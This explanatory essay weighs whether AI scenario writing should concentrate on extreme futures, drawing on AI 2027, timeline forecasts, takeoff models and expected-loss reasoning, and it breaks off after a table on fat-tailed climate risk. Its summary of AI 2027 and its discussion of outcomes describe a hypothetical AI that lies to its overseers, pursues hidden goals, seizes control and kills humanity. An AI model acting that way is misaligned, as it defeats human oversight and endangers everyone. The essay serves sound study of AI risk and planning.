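# Should AI scenario writing concentrate on extreme, high-stakes futures?

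## What is the dispute about extreme AI scenarios?

An AI scenario is a detailed account of one way artificial intelligence and the world around it could develop. Companies, governments and independent researchers write scenarios to think through decisions they may face before anyone knows how capable AI systems will become. Many of the most widely read scenarios describe progress too fast for institutions to keep up with, or outcomes as bad as human extinction. Defenders of this emphasis argue that decisions matter most in such futures. Critics say it misleads readers about what is likely and diverts planning from more probable futures.

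*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) has become the standard example of an extreme scenario. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its programming in early 2027 and then the rest of its research. By the end of the year, OpenBrain has superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. China has stolen one of the company's systems and is only months behind when researchers find signs that OpenBrain's AI has been lying to them and has goals of its own. In the "race" ending, the company continues anyway, the government deploys the AI throughout the military and the economy, and in 2030 the AI kills all humans with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company returns to a weaker AI that people can monitor and later builds a superintelligence that serves its overseers. This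 leaves a small committee of executives and officials with power over everyone else, which they use largely well. Rodriguez and Cox report that millions of people have read the scenario, including the US vice president, JD Vance.

### Scenarios, forecasts and the price of detail

A forecast is a statement of how likely an outcome is or when someone expects it, such as "There is a 30 percent chance that AI will do most office work by 2035." A scenario doesn't have to include a probability or an expected date. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI governance, treats a scenario as a set of uncertain features of the world, each fixed at one value, often with a narrative. For example, three possible arrival dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and three levels of difficulty in making it safe combine to give nine scenarios. AGI is roughly AI that can do most economically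 valuable work as well as people can. A planner can test a policy against all nine scenarios instead of planning for only one. If the policy works in some and fails in others, the planner has to forecast which group is more likely.

Nine is manageable, but real exercises quickly exceed it. Convergence Analysis describes a study by Kilian and colleagues with 14 uncertain features, which allow more than 15 million combinations. The study ended with four written scenarios. Anyone who writes scenarios selects a few from many possibilities, and the dispute is about how to select them.

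Each detail a writer adds to a scenario lowers the chance that the whole scenario will come true. Suppose a forecaster sees a 40 percent chance that some company will hand all its AI research to AI systems by the end of 2028. If that happens, she gives a 30 percent chance that a foreign state will steal the systems, and if the theft happens, a 50 percent chance that the company's government will respond by speeding up. The chance of the full sequence is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 6 percent. The full sequence cannot be more probable than its first step, because the first step happens whenever all three do, even though the longer story may be more gripping and more believable.

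The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, used this arithmetic to argue against the race ending. He supposed that it needs eight separate developments, gave each a 5 percent chance, treated them as independent, and arrived at about 4 in 100 billion. That result depends almost entirely on the 5 percent figure and the assumption of independence. The steps of a story tend to depend on one another. For example, a company is a likelier target for theft if its AI does all its research. If each of the eight steps had a 70 percent chance given the steps before it, the product would be about 6 percent. The same multiplication also applies to calm stories. A month-by-month account of the next decade in which AI spreads slowly through offices and hospitals, with specific laws and growth figures, is almost certain to be wrong too. So the improbability of one exact plot doesn't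 count against extreme scenarios in particular. The comparison that matters is between broad classes of future, such as those in which people lose control of AI and those in which they keep it.

Eli Lifland, one of the five writers of the scenario, acknowledged on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that vague claims are likelier to be true, but said it is still worth gaming things out in detail and offering specific hypotheses. He also described a problem with always choosing the likeliest next step. If some drastic event has a 3 percent chance of happening in any given month, a writer who works this way will never include one, even though the chance of at least one over two years is about 52 percent. A story built entirely from likely steps can therefore turn out calmer than the world probably will.

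### Mode, median, tail and expected loss

A forecaster who is unsure of a date can spread probability over many years. Say she puts 20 percent on 2030, 15 percent on 2031, 10 percent each on 2032 and 2033, and spreads the remaining 45 percent over later decades. The mode, the single most likely year, is 2030. The median, the point with half the probability on each side, falls in 2033. The tail is the thin stretch at the distribution's far end, where each individual outcome is unlikely. Distributions for AI often have this lopsided shape because the predicted development cannot arrive earlier than today but could arrive very late.

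Readers have confused the mode of a forecast with its median. Many took the title of *AI 2027* as the date by which the team thought superhuman AI was more likely than not to arrive. In November 2025, *AI 2027* added a note to its page explaining that 2027 had been the team's most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later.

A planner needs to know both how likely each outcome is and how much harm it would do. Expected loss combines the two by multiplying each outcome's probability by its harm and adding the results. If there is a 50 percent chance of a $10 billion loss and a 1 percent chance of a $2 trillion loss, the expected loss is $5 billion plus $20 billion, and four-fifths of it comes from an event that will almost certainly not happen. An outcome like this, judged unlikely but with very large consequences, is a high-stakes tail.

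### Three ways to be extreme

An AI scenario can be extreme in how soon it happens, how quickly it unfolds, or how it turns out. People often argue as if these three always went together.

The date when powerful AI first arrives depends on what counts as arrival. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the US research organisation RAND, distinguish three moments: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when products widely use it; and when it visibly changes the economy or the balance of power. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, argues that lasting disagreement among experts is a reason to spread probability over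 a wide range of arrival dates instead of joining the "short" or "long" camp.

Researchers use "takeoff" to describe how quickly AI improves after reaching roughly human level. In a fast takeoff, it becomes far superhuman within months or a few years. Definitions vary, however. Sarma and colleagues recount that the philosopher Nick Bostrom reserved "fast" for minutes to days, while the AI researcher Paul Christiano used economic growth as his measure, calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it ever doubles over a one-year period. Even a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition would be startling. *AI 2027* depicts superintelligence arriving about a year after automated programming, but treats a pace up to five times slower or faster as plausible.

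AGI could arrive soon and then improve gradually, so an early date does not imply a fast takeoff. The two tend to go together, though. Ajeya Cotra, who has built influential forecasting models, notes that someone who expects a slower takeoff will probably also expect a later start. AI could also improve very quickly within one company while the wider economy barely changes, leaving outsiders with little sign of what was happening.

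The outcome is how good or bad things turn out to be. The worst outcomes are what Convergence Analysis and others call existential catastrophes: human extinction, permanent loss of human control, or a lasting dystopia. A huge cyberattack or an AI-driven market crash would be a lesser disaster. *AI 2027* shows that similar dates and speeds can lead to very different outcomes. In both of its endings, superintelligence arrives at great speed and within a few years of 2025, but one leads to extinction and the other to prosperity under a small ruling group. The same team's later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is dramatic but neither early nor catastrophic. In it, the United States and China agree to hold back development, so superintelligence arrives in 2040 after what Rodriguez and Cox describe as a cautious decade.

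Evidence on one of the three features settles little about the others. A critic can show that 2027 was too early without showing that AI will stay under control when it does come, and a defender's case that extinction would be terrible does not establish that takeoff will be fast. The features also interact. Convergence Analysis gives the example of someone who would generally prefer AGI in twenty years to AGI in five, but might prefer the earlier date if making AI safe turned out to be easy.

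### The two positions

The strongest case for concentrating on extreme futures holds even if they are unlikely. Planners have limited time and should spend it where thinking ahead makes the most difference. If AI develops gradually and does moderate harm, governments and companies can watch what happens and correct their mistakes. If it becomes far superhuman within a year, they will have to rely on whatever they prepared beforehand. Lifland told AXRP that slower takeoffs feel less pressing to him because people can do something about them later. Sarma and colleagues compare this to defence planning, where a war over Taiwan or another attack like that of September 11, 2001 calls for thorough preparation even if officials think it improbable. *AI 2027* makes the same Taiwan comparison, but it aimed for predictive accuracy and did not treat its story as a remote contingency.

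The critics with the strongest case agree that an AI catastrophe would be terrible, but they object to the effect of reading about one after another. Vivid stories can make an event seem more likely without giving any evidence that it is, and attention to one future leaves less for others. Marcus makes both complaints about the 2025 scenario. He writes that people love concrete stories but are poor at estimating probabilities from them, and he thinks the story pushes governments toward short-term measures such as export controls and away from long-term research into AI that is easier to make safe. Sarma and colleagues, who set out both sides, add that the harms of excessive precaution are hard to see. Hasty regulation may protect large companies from smaller rivals or discourage useful research, and no one can count the inventions that nobody pursued. They also warn that appeals to unlikely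 catastrophes, taken far enough, can justify almost any amount of spending.

These positions can both be correct. The same set of worst-case scenarios might help a defence ministry make better plans and leave newspaper readers with a less accurate idea of the future.

### What each side has to show

One condition for defending a focus on extreme scenarios is that the stakes are high enough to make up for the low probability. A future with a 1 percent chance must be more than fifty times as harmful as one with a 50 percent chance to contribute more expected loss. Human extinction easily meets that threshold, but it is much less obvious that a bad decade in the labour market would.

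There must also be something useful to do in advance. A horrifying future that nobody can influence is not decision-relevant, because considering it could not change what anyone should do now. How much people can influence early and fast futures is disputed. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* compares different dates for the full automation of AI research. It concludes that work to prevent AI from seizing power probably achieves most if that date is two to ten years away, while work to improve the future in worlds that avoid such a seizure probably achieves most if it is more than ten years away.

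Finally, the case for concentrating on extreme futures depends on their getting too little attention now. In 2025, *AI 2027* stated that very few people had even tried to describe a plausible path through the development of superintelligence, and that it was written to fill this gap. Such a claim becomes weaker as more accounts are published. The first careful account of a neglected danger may be much more valuable than the twentieth, even if the danger is just as great.

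The critics need evidence of either distortion or displacement. To show distortion, they would have to find that people who read an extreme scenario rate it as more likely than similar people who did not, and that the difference is larger than the arguments in the text justify. The second condition matters because readers who learn of a good reason for concern should become more concerned. To show displacement, they would have to find that the scenarios drew money, staff or political time away from more likely problems. This is difficult because an alarming story might instead lead a government to do more about AI of every kind. Marcus gives reasons to expect both effects but does not measure either one.

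To show that extreme futures are overrepresented, meaning that they fill a larger share of scenarios than their probability warrants, critics need an estimate of that probability.

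## Are the extreme AI futures actually unlikely?

The argument for preparing for improbable disasters assumes that extreme AI futures are improbable. Several prominent forecasters no longer consider the arrival dates in these scenarios improbable. Forecasters agree less about speed and outcome.

### Arrival dates

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), the team behind *AI 2027*, forecast on 10 November that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. At roughly that point, a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The team also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that "top-expert-dominating AI", which beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028. The forecasts assume that nobody substantially slows development on purpose.

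Lifland and colleagues took their main evidence from METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, which is five months ahead of the pace in their 2025 scenario. When they extended recent trends in several simple ways, the superhuman researcher arrived between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to simulations that match METR's estimate, gave a median arrival date of February 2027.

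In August, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large acceleration by November below 4 percent. A surprise of that size is a reason to be careful with both the old and new dates, especially since the team could not establish why its model had gone wrong. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) estimates a somewhat less than 50 percent chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027. He would still be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, unless there is a slowdown.

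Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50 percent, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Minimal AGI is an easier milestone, an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. To qualify, a system would have to pass a broad set of such tasks, and then teams with full access to it would have to search for months without finding a weak point. Legg expected full AGI, which could also match exceptional feats such as new scientific theories, to take another three to six years.

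A panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, gave much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their forecasts from between 20 April and 11 May. The institute asked how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, and in what year this will happen if it does. AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance. Assuming it happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, and a median year of 2047.

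The 2050 figure assumes that AGI arrives this century, so it slightly overstates the panel's confidence. Someone who held all the median expert's views would see a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and a 20 percent chance by 2039, and would consider AGI in 2027 very unlikely.

### Why the dates are so far apart

The way a milestone is defined can change its forecast date by decades. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2023 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for forecasts. The median was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines. Rewording a question about the same milestone shifted answers by 10 to 15 years.

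Legg's low bar explains much of the gap between his date and the panel's. A lower bar can't explain the gap between the panel and the *AI 2027* team, because the team's top-expert-dominating AI has to be more capable than the panel's AGI. The panel's AGI must also be available at a tolerable price, and a majority of panelists must recognise it. These conditions might add a few years to the panel's date, but the gap is more than twenty years.

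The polling date explains another part of the gap. The panel answered about half a year before the November update, when the *AI 2027* team also expected a longer wait. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in April Lifland moved his median for an automated coder from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is an AI that a company would keep even if it had to dismiss all its human software engineers. His median for top-expert-dominating AI also became about a year and a half earlier, at roughly mid-2033. So even in the same spring, he and the median expert were more than fifteen years apart.

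Most of what remains is real disagreement, and recent experience favours the earlier dates. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. For example, the panel's median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the poll had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours. Forecasters who underestimate progress in software can still be right that law, medicine and management will take much longer, but the panel's median is a weak basis for calling an early arrival a remote possibility.

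### A likely year that probably won't happen

The *AI 2027* team has often changed its forecast dates. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the median AGI dates of Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
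| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when the scenario appeared | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |

The forecasts then moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August he gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and by November he and the others expected one in 2027. The milestones differ, so these later figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table, but the direction is clear. In January 2026, anyone who called a 2027 arrival a tail event could have cited Lifland, but ten months later Lifland thought that AI would probably take over AI research in 2027.

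Neither man's median was 2027 when the scenario appeared, although Lifland told AXRP that practically everyone on the team saw it as one of the most likely years. These views are compatible if the probability distribution is lopsided. For example, a forecaster in early 2025 might give AGI a 4 percent chance of arriving that year, 10 percent for 2026, 14 percent for 2027, 9 percent for 2028, 7 percent for 2029, 5 percent for 2030 and 4 percent for 2031, with the other 47 percent spread over later years. The most likely year is then 2027, but the cumulative probability is only 49 percent by the end of 2030 and passes 50 percent in 2031, so the median is four years later.

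Lifland expects such a long tail because spending on chips and the number of researchers have been growing too fast to sustain into the 2030s. If AGI needs only a few more years of this growth, it will come soon. If it needs much more, the growth will slow first and the wait could be long.

In the example, the forecaster's best single guess, 2027, still has an 86 percent chance of being wrong. Setting a story in 2027 is reasonable because every other year is less likely, but it is not reasonable to plan as if AGI will arrive that year.

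### How fast takeoff would be

On the *AXRP* episode, Lifland gave a median of two years between an automated coder and superintelligence, and an 80th percentile of about ten years, perhaps a bit more. He therefore thought a takeoff within a few years was more likely than not. The episode came out in August 2026, but the arrival dates he cites match his January forecasts. Superintelligence has a demanding definition here, since its lead over the best human must be twice as large as the best human's lead over the median human.

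This range is wide because it depends on a feedback loop that nobody has measured well. In the team's current model, better software makes AI better at "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and interpreting their results. Better taste makes research more productive, which improves the software further, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. A tenfold gain in software efficiency multiplies research output by 10 to the power *M*, while the next tenfold gain requires the accumulated stock of research to grow by a factor of 10 to the power *β*. Each tenfold gain therefore takes 10 to the power (*β* − *M*) times as long as the one before.

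If *β* is 1 and *M* is 1.2, each gain takes about 63 percent as long as the last, and progress accelerates until it nears some physical or computational limit. If *M* is 0.8, each gain takes about 58 percent longer than the last, and the explosion never starts. The team estimates *M* partly by asking people at AI companies how much better their best researchers' taste is than the median researcher's, and partly from how quickly AI passed through the human range in other fields. This evidence is too rough to distinguish 0.8 from 1.2 with much confidence.

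Lifland expects an early arrival to go with a fast takeoff because of the same uncertainty. If AI companies automate coding soon, that will mean automating it took relatively little computing power and few new ideas, and the remaining steps will probably need less of both too.

Since that interview, the evidence has been mixed. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their arrival dates slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. But they also changed their model in a way that lowers the chance of very fast takeoffs, and estimated real progress at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*. The November forecast is much more dramatic. If a superhuman researcher appears during 2027, a 35 to 65 percent chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 leaves less than a year between the two.

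In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) disagrees with the team about that step. Tadepalli had largely confirmed METR's findings in an earlier explainer, but points out that they concern only the automation of AI research. An AI that excels at AI research may still need data from medicine, law or engineering before it can beat experts in those fields, and collecting the data could take years. METR's evidence gives people who already expected this bottleneck no reason to change their minds. METR (2025) had already run a pilot survey of 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters because people who accepted the same measurements of automated research drew very different conclusions about what would follow.

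A larger group of experts thought very rapid progress unlikely but far from negligible. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert gave 23 percent to a "rapid progress" scenario for 2030. The institute later revised its report because it had asked experts to predict the panel's eventual verdict, which is not quite the same as asking how likely the scenario was. The figure is also about a year old. Even so, it is too high for a planner to treat rapid progress as a remote possibility.

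### How bad the outcome would be

Experts expect enormous effects from AI more readily than disastrous ones. In the spring 2026 panel, they gave AI a 24 percent chance of mattering as much by 2040 as agriculture has, and a further 11 percent chance of mattering as much as the rise of humans. Yet 57.5 percent expected its overall effect on the United States over the next twenty years to be somewhat or very positive. Experts who gave those positive answers may still see a serious risk of catastrophe. Someone who sees an 80 percent chance of great benefits and a 20 percent chance of disaster could answer "somewhat positive".

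Depending on the question, 38 to 51 percent of the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues saw at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

Lifland separates loss of control from extinction. He put the chance that a misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its makers did not intend, would kill everyone if it took over at below 50 percent. Many of his co-authors were close to 50 percent when they wrote the scenario. The overall chance of extinction from this cause must be lower, because a takeover might not happen. For example, someone who sees a 60 percent chance of a takeover and a 45 percent chance that it ends in extinction should put the overall chance at 27 percent. Lifland is unsure that the AI would choose to kill everyone, because an AI that controlled the world's industry could keep humans alive with very little of its resources,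 so even slight concern for them might be enough.

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study for RAND, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon found that killing every human through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate damage to the climate would be immensely difficult. People are too numerous and too widely scattered for existing nuclear arsenals to reach them all. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of 8 billion people would leave 800,000 alive, many of them in isolated places and aware of the danger. An AI would have to intend extinction, gain control of important physical systems, hide its plans or persuade people to help, and then keep itself running with nobody to maintain its power plants and chip factories. Vermeer and his colleagues did not rule this out, but they thought it would probably take long enough for people to notice and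 respond.

This is a strong objection to stories about an AI that escapes from a laboratory and wipes out humanity within weeks. It is weaker against *AI 2027*, where the AI waits until 2030 to kill people. By then, governments have let it build robot factories, power stations and chip plants, so it can survive without people and hunt down survivors. Lifland places the point of no return at the end of 2027, more than two years before anyone dies. If he is right, the time Vermeer and his colleagues count on for a response would come too late. The difficulty of killing everyone makes sudden extinction implausible, but it does little to show that people would keep control.

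The warnings from November 2026 are also about control. Mowshowitz calls it realistic, though unlikely, that humanity will pass the point of no return in 2027. He reports that Paul Christiano sees a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months. Neither warning includes a probability of extinction, and the change in Lifland's arrival dates doesn't turn his conditional estimate into a forecast of extinction.

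### Why the calmest story is not a safe guess

Even a writer who thinks each of these dangers is unlikely would be wrong to leave out all dramatic events. Lifland's shock, which has a 3 percent chance of happening each month, has about a 67 percent chance of happening at least once in three years (1 − 0.97^36, if the months are independent).

Sensible writers still produce uneventful stories partly because an uneventful story is much more likely than any particular story with a shock. The uneventful version has a 33 percent chance, while a version with a single shock in, say, the fourteenth month has about a 1 percent chance. But there are so many possible stories with shocks that together they are twice as likely as the uneventful one. Leaving shocks out therefore gives a writer the best chance of describing events exactly, but a writer who wants the story to resemble the way the world usually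 goes should include one and accept that the details will almost certainly be wrong. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably contained too few wild events, though he adds that each extra one would have given critics another improbable detail to attack.

The argument supports eventful scenarios, but these need not be catastrophic. A war over Taiwan, a collapse in AI investment, and a sudden treaty are all shocks that could delay superintelligence. A writer who includes only shocks that speed up AI or make it more dangerous needs another justification.

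### Who needs a further argument

Whether an extreme future is unlikely depends on whose probabilities one uses and which part of the story one means. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027, so they can justify writing about it on the grounds that it is likely. Someone who shares the median expert's view can't give that reason for a story set in 2027 and needs another, usually the size of the harm. Many authors will be able to defend some parts of a story as likely but not others. Lifland can defend the early date and the fast takeoff in the race ending as close to what he expects, but he thinks that even a misaligned AI in full control would more likely than not leave some humans alive, so he too needs an argument that does not rest on likelihood alone to justify depicting the deaths of everyone on Earth.

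## Why might unlikely futures deserve most of the attention?

People who think an AI catastrophe is improbable may still have good reason to spend most of their planning on it. A large expected loss is not enough to justify this, because planners can do nothing about a loss they cannot reduce. They also need to know how much of the harm their work would prevent. A simple formula combines the three quantities:

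*value of planning = probability of the future × harm if it happens × share of the harm that planning averts*

### A worked example

Suppose a government is considering three AI futures. In "gradual change", AI spreads slowly and some workers lose their jobs. In "disruption", whole industries cut staff within a few years and cyberattacks repeatedly shut down hospitals. In "catastrophe", people permanently lose control of AI. The figures are illustrative, and they count the harm from gradual change as 1.

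| Future | Probability | Harm | Expected loss | Share averted | Value of planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual change | 0.80 | 1 | 0.8 | 20% | 0.16 |
| Disruption | 0.15 | 10 | 1.5 | 10% | 0.15 |
| Catastrophe | 0.05 | 200 | 10 | 1% | 0.10 |

Catastrophe accounts for 10 of the 12.3 units of expected loss, or about 81 percent, yet planning for it ranks last. Governments have long experience with retraining schemes and unemployment insurance, but nobody has tested a way to control AI far more capable than people. The example therefore assumes that planning is much less effective against catastrophe than against job loss.

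A small change in that assumption reverses the order. If planning averts 5 percent of the harm from catastrophe, its value is 0.50, about three times the value of planning for either of the other futures. Planning for catastrophe is worth as much as planning for gradual change if it averts 1.6 percent of the harm, since 10 × 0.016 is 0.16. A plan could do this by lowering the probability of catastrophe from 5 percent to 4.92 percent, but that change is too small to observe, so nobody could show that the plan had achieved it. Two people who agree on how likely and how bad a catastrophe would be can therefore still disagree about whether to plan for it.

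Under the formula, a 5 percent chance of losing 200 is exactly as bad as a certain loss of 10. People who buy fire insurance don't think this way, since on average they pay more in premiums than they get back. A society that felt the same way about ruin would give catastrophe more weight than it has in the table.

A plan made for one future can also help in another, which the table leaves out. Better security at AI companies, for example, would help against ordinary criminals as well as against an AI that tries to escape. If planning for catastrophe also averted 5 percent of the harm from disruption, its value would rise from 0.10 to 0.175, the highest in the table. But if planning for disruption averted just 0.5 percent of the harm from catastrophe, its value would rise from 0.15 to 0.20.

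### Diminishing returns

Planning for a future becomes less valuable as more people do it, because the first planners usually take the best opportunities. In the optimistic case, the first team to work on catastrophe averts 5 percent of the harm. If each further team achieves half as much as the one before, the first team is worth 0.5, the second 0.25, and the third 0.125. A government with five teams should therefore assign the first two to catastrophe, the third to gradual change (0.16), the fourth to disruption (0.15), and the fifth to catastrophe.

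Even with diminishing returns, three of the five teams still go to catastrophe, so an unlikely future can deserve most of the attention. But diminishing returns do set a limit, because if ten teams were already working on catastrophe, an eleventh would be worth about 0.0005 and would do far more good almost anywhere else. The same reasoning applies to people who write scenarios, although the right mix for a whole set of scenarios raises further questions.

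### What can wait

Planners must also decide what to do first. Lifland finds slower takeoffs less pressing because, as he put it on AXRP, "we can do stuff about them later". If he is right, planners should compare what they would lose by waiting to prepare for each scenario.

Suppose that waiting three years to start planning would reduce the share of harm a government averts from 20 to 18 percent for gradual change, and from 10 to 8 percent for disruption. Starting today then gains only 0.016 for gradual change (0.8 × 0.02) and 0.03 for disruption (1.5 × 0.02). If catastrophe would come too quickly for later planning to help, starting today gains the full 0.10. This puts planning for catastrophe first, even though it still averts only 1 percent of the harm.

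This argument assumes that people can correct the effects of slow change, but some slow changes are irreversible. The economist Martin Weitzman (2011) compares two pollutants in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. Sulphur dioxide leaves the air quickly, so a government can wait to see how much damage it does and then cut emissions. Climate change is slow, but waiting is a poor policy for it because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. If its concentration peaked at 800 parts per million and all emissions then stopped for good, about 650 would remain after a century and 500 after a thousand years, compared with 280 before the industrial revolution.

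Some slow AI futures may resemble the buildup of carbon dioxide. Forethought mentions "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence as AI takes over more of their decisions, and notes that researchers have only recently begun to analyse it in depth. A society might notice this only after it had come to depend on those AI systems. Lifland's argument works better for temporary unemployment than for a loss of power that becomes harder to undo every year.

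Some useful work also takes too long to postpone. Forethought's examples are building a community of AI safety researchers in China, reaching students, and supporting junior politicians who may later hold important offices. If a three-year delay cut the share averted under gradual change from 20 percent to 5 percent, starting today would be worth 0.12, more than the 0.10 for catastrophe.

Lifland also said that slower takeoffs are sometimes harder to analyse. This may explain why scenario writers avoid them, but it is no reason to think they matter less.

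### Do fast futures leave enough time?

Rapid AI progress makes early preparation urgent but also less likely to succeed. Forethought compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 world, there are no binding international agreements on advanced AI, and most governments and industries have barely adopted the technology. Money does not help much, because there is too little time to start the projects and train the researchers needed to use tens of billions of dollars well.

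A later date gives resources time to build up. Forethought reports that the effective altruism community, whose members do much of the work on AI safety, has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. Eight more years at that rate would multiply its resources by two to six. A slower takeoff would also make safety methods more effective. Many of the most promising methods use a trusted, weaker AI to monitor or train a stronger one, which becomes difficult if the stronger one improves too quickly.

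Work aimed at an early date has advantages too. Fewer people are working on the problem, so each one contributes more, and many safety researchers already have close ties to the companies that would build the AI. Forethought therefore suggests that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should probably concentrate on early dates, while funders should look closer to 2035. Since it published this advice in January 2026, the time left before the end of 2027 has shrunk from almost two years to about one. Fewer projects can now finish in time, which strengthens the case against new long-term investments aimed at that date.

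Preventing an AI takeover also achieves more if people use their freedom well afterward. The Forethought comparison estimated that a future without a takeover would be worth about 30 to 50 percent more if automation came in 2035 rather than 2027, mainly because a rushed transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. On the higher estimate, reducing takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world would do as much good as reducing it by about one and a half points in the 2027 world. The researchers called many of their inputs guesses and said that repeating the exercise on another day could have changed the ranking.

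*AI 2027* offers some indirect evidence that people may be able to do little if AI advances quickly. Lifland told AXRP that the team tried to write a version in which humanity had a more comfortable margin of safety. They had trouble finding one that seemed realistic, because making AI safe might take much longer than the two or three months a company in a close race could plausibly slow down for. In the published "slowdown" ending, humanity barely avoids disaster.

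Lifland still found the attempt valuable, with good reason. Trying to write a plausible success is one way to estimate the share of harm that planning can avert, which the formula requires. If a team of specialists can't describe how a country could get through a one-year takeoff safely, its government should put more effort into preventing such a takeoff than into managing one.

In *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord recommends that governments, academics and civil society give early arrival somewhat more weight than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. But he suspects that people who already work on AI safety may have gone beyond hedging and started to bet on an early date.

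Ord gives the example of deciding whether to write another book. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and he put the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so a new book would keep about 80 percent of its expected value. If the best long-term project is several times better than the best short-term one, a 20 percent reduction does not change the choice. But the calculation depends heavily on the forecast. If the chance were 70 percent, as the *AI 2027* team's November dates might suggest, the book would keep only 30 percent of its expected value.

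### A low bar for large harms

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. This rule does not require anyone to rank futures. Price was responding to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday because AI poses risks today.

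Hospitals follow this rule when they check for heart attacks. Emergency departments test many patients who turn out to be healthy, because missing a heart attack is much worse than running unnecessary tests. Criminal courts accept that some guilty people will go free to avoid convicting the innocent. In both cases, the side whose mistakes would do more damage has to meet a higher standard of proof. Price therefore argues that people who want to set aside the risk of extinction from AI need much stronger evidence than people who want to investigate it.

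Commercial aviation has about 100,000 flights a day and roughly three serious accidents a year, or around one accident per 10 million flights. Price treats this rate as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. The comparison is loose because AI has no equivalent of a flight. But a one in 10 million chance of killing 8 billion people still amounts to 800 expected deaths, and a 1 percent chance amounts to 80 million, so such a risk deserves study even without a precise probability.

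The rule determines which risks people should take seriously, but not how much time they should spend on each. A risk can easily pass Price's test and still come last in the table because nobody knows what to do about it. Price wants researchers and regulators to address immediate and long-term AI risks together, and compares ignoring either kind to tying one hand behind one's back. His argument strongly supports including extreme futures in planning, but only weakly supports concentrating on them.

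### When the tail is heavy

A stronger case for concentrating on extremes is that, as outcomes become more extreme, their harm may grow faster than their probability falls. Weitzman describes this as a race between the two. If harm grows faster, the most extreme outcomes contribute most of the expected loss.

He illustrates the race with the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. He fitted two probability distributions to the same central estimates, a 50 percent chance of at least 3°C and a 15 percent chance of at least 4.5°C. One was the normal distribution, or bell curve, which has a thin tail. The other was a Pareto distribution, which has a fat tail, meaning its probabilities fall much more slowly as warming increases.

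| Eventual warming | Chance with a thin tail | Chance with a fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3°C | 50% | 50% |
| At least 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| At least 6°C | 2% | 6% |
| At least 10°C | about 1 in 1.4 million | 1.4% |
| At least 12°C | about 1 in 3 billion | 0.8% |

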